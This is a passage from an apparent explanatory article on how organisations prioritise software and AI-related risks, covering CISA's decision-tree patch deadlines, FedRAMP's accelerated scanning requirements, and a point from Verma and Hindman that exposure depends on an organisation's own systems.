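- A search finds 100 planted emails in three months, which is eight times the assumed rate.
- Employees approve most of the fake requests.
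- The personnel department starts using the assistant to compare applicants.

### What organisations do in practice

There is little evidence on how companies rank AI risks in practice, but the US government's new deadlines show how organisations are changing the way they handle ordinary software flaws. Agencies used to have the same deadline for every known exploited flaw, according to the security vendor Tenable. From 7 December 2026 they must use the decision tree, which sets deadlines ranging from three days to the next upgrade. CISA warns that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks, and suggests that other organisations use the same approach.

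Cloud providers have been slower to change. In June 2026, most services certified under FedRAMP's older rules still relied on monthly scans for flaws, which FedRAMP called insufficient. A better method had been available for months, but providers didn't treat it as urgent until they risked losing government customers. FedRAMP had planned to make its new rules mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. After CISA's order, it brought the date forward to 7 December 2026, and services that still don't comply after 7 March 2027 will lose their certification.

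An organisation can't answer all four of the tree's questions by buying data on flaws. Verma and Hindman (2026) point out in *SSVC just got teeth. Half the decision was never in the CVE* that three are about the flaw, while the fourth, exposure, depends on the organisation's own systems. They work for Securin, a security vendor, but their point is sound, because an organisation can't tell whether outsiders can reach an assistant it doesn't know it has.
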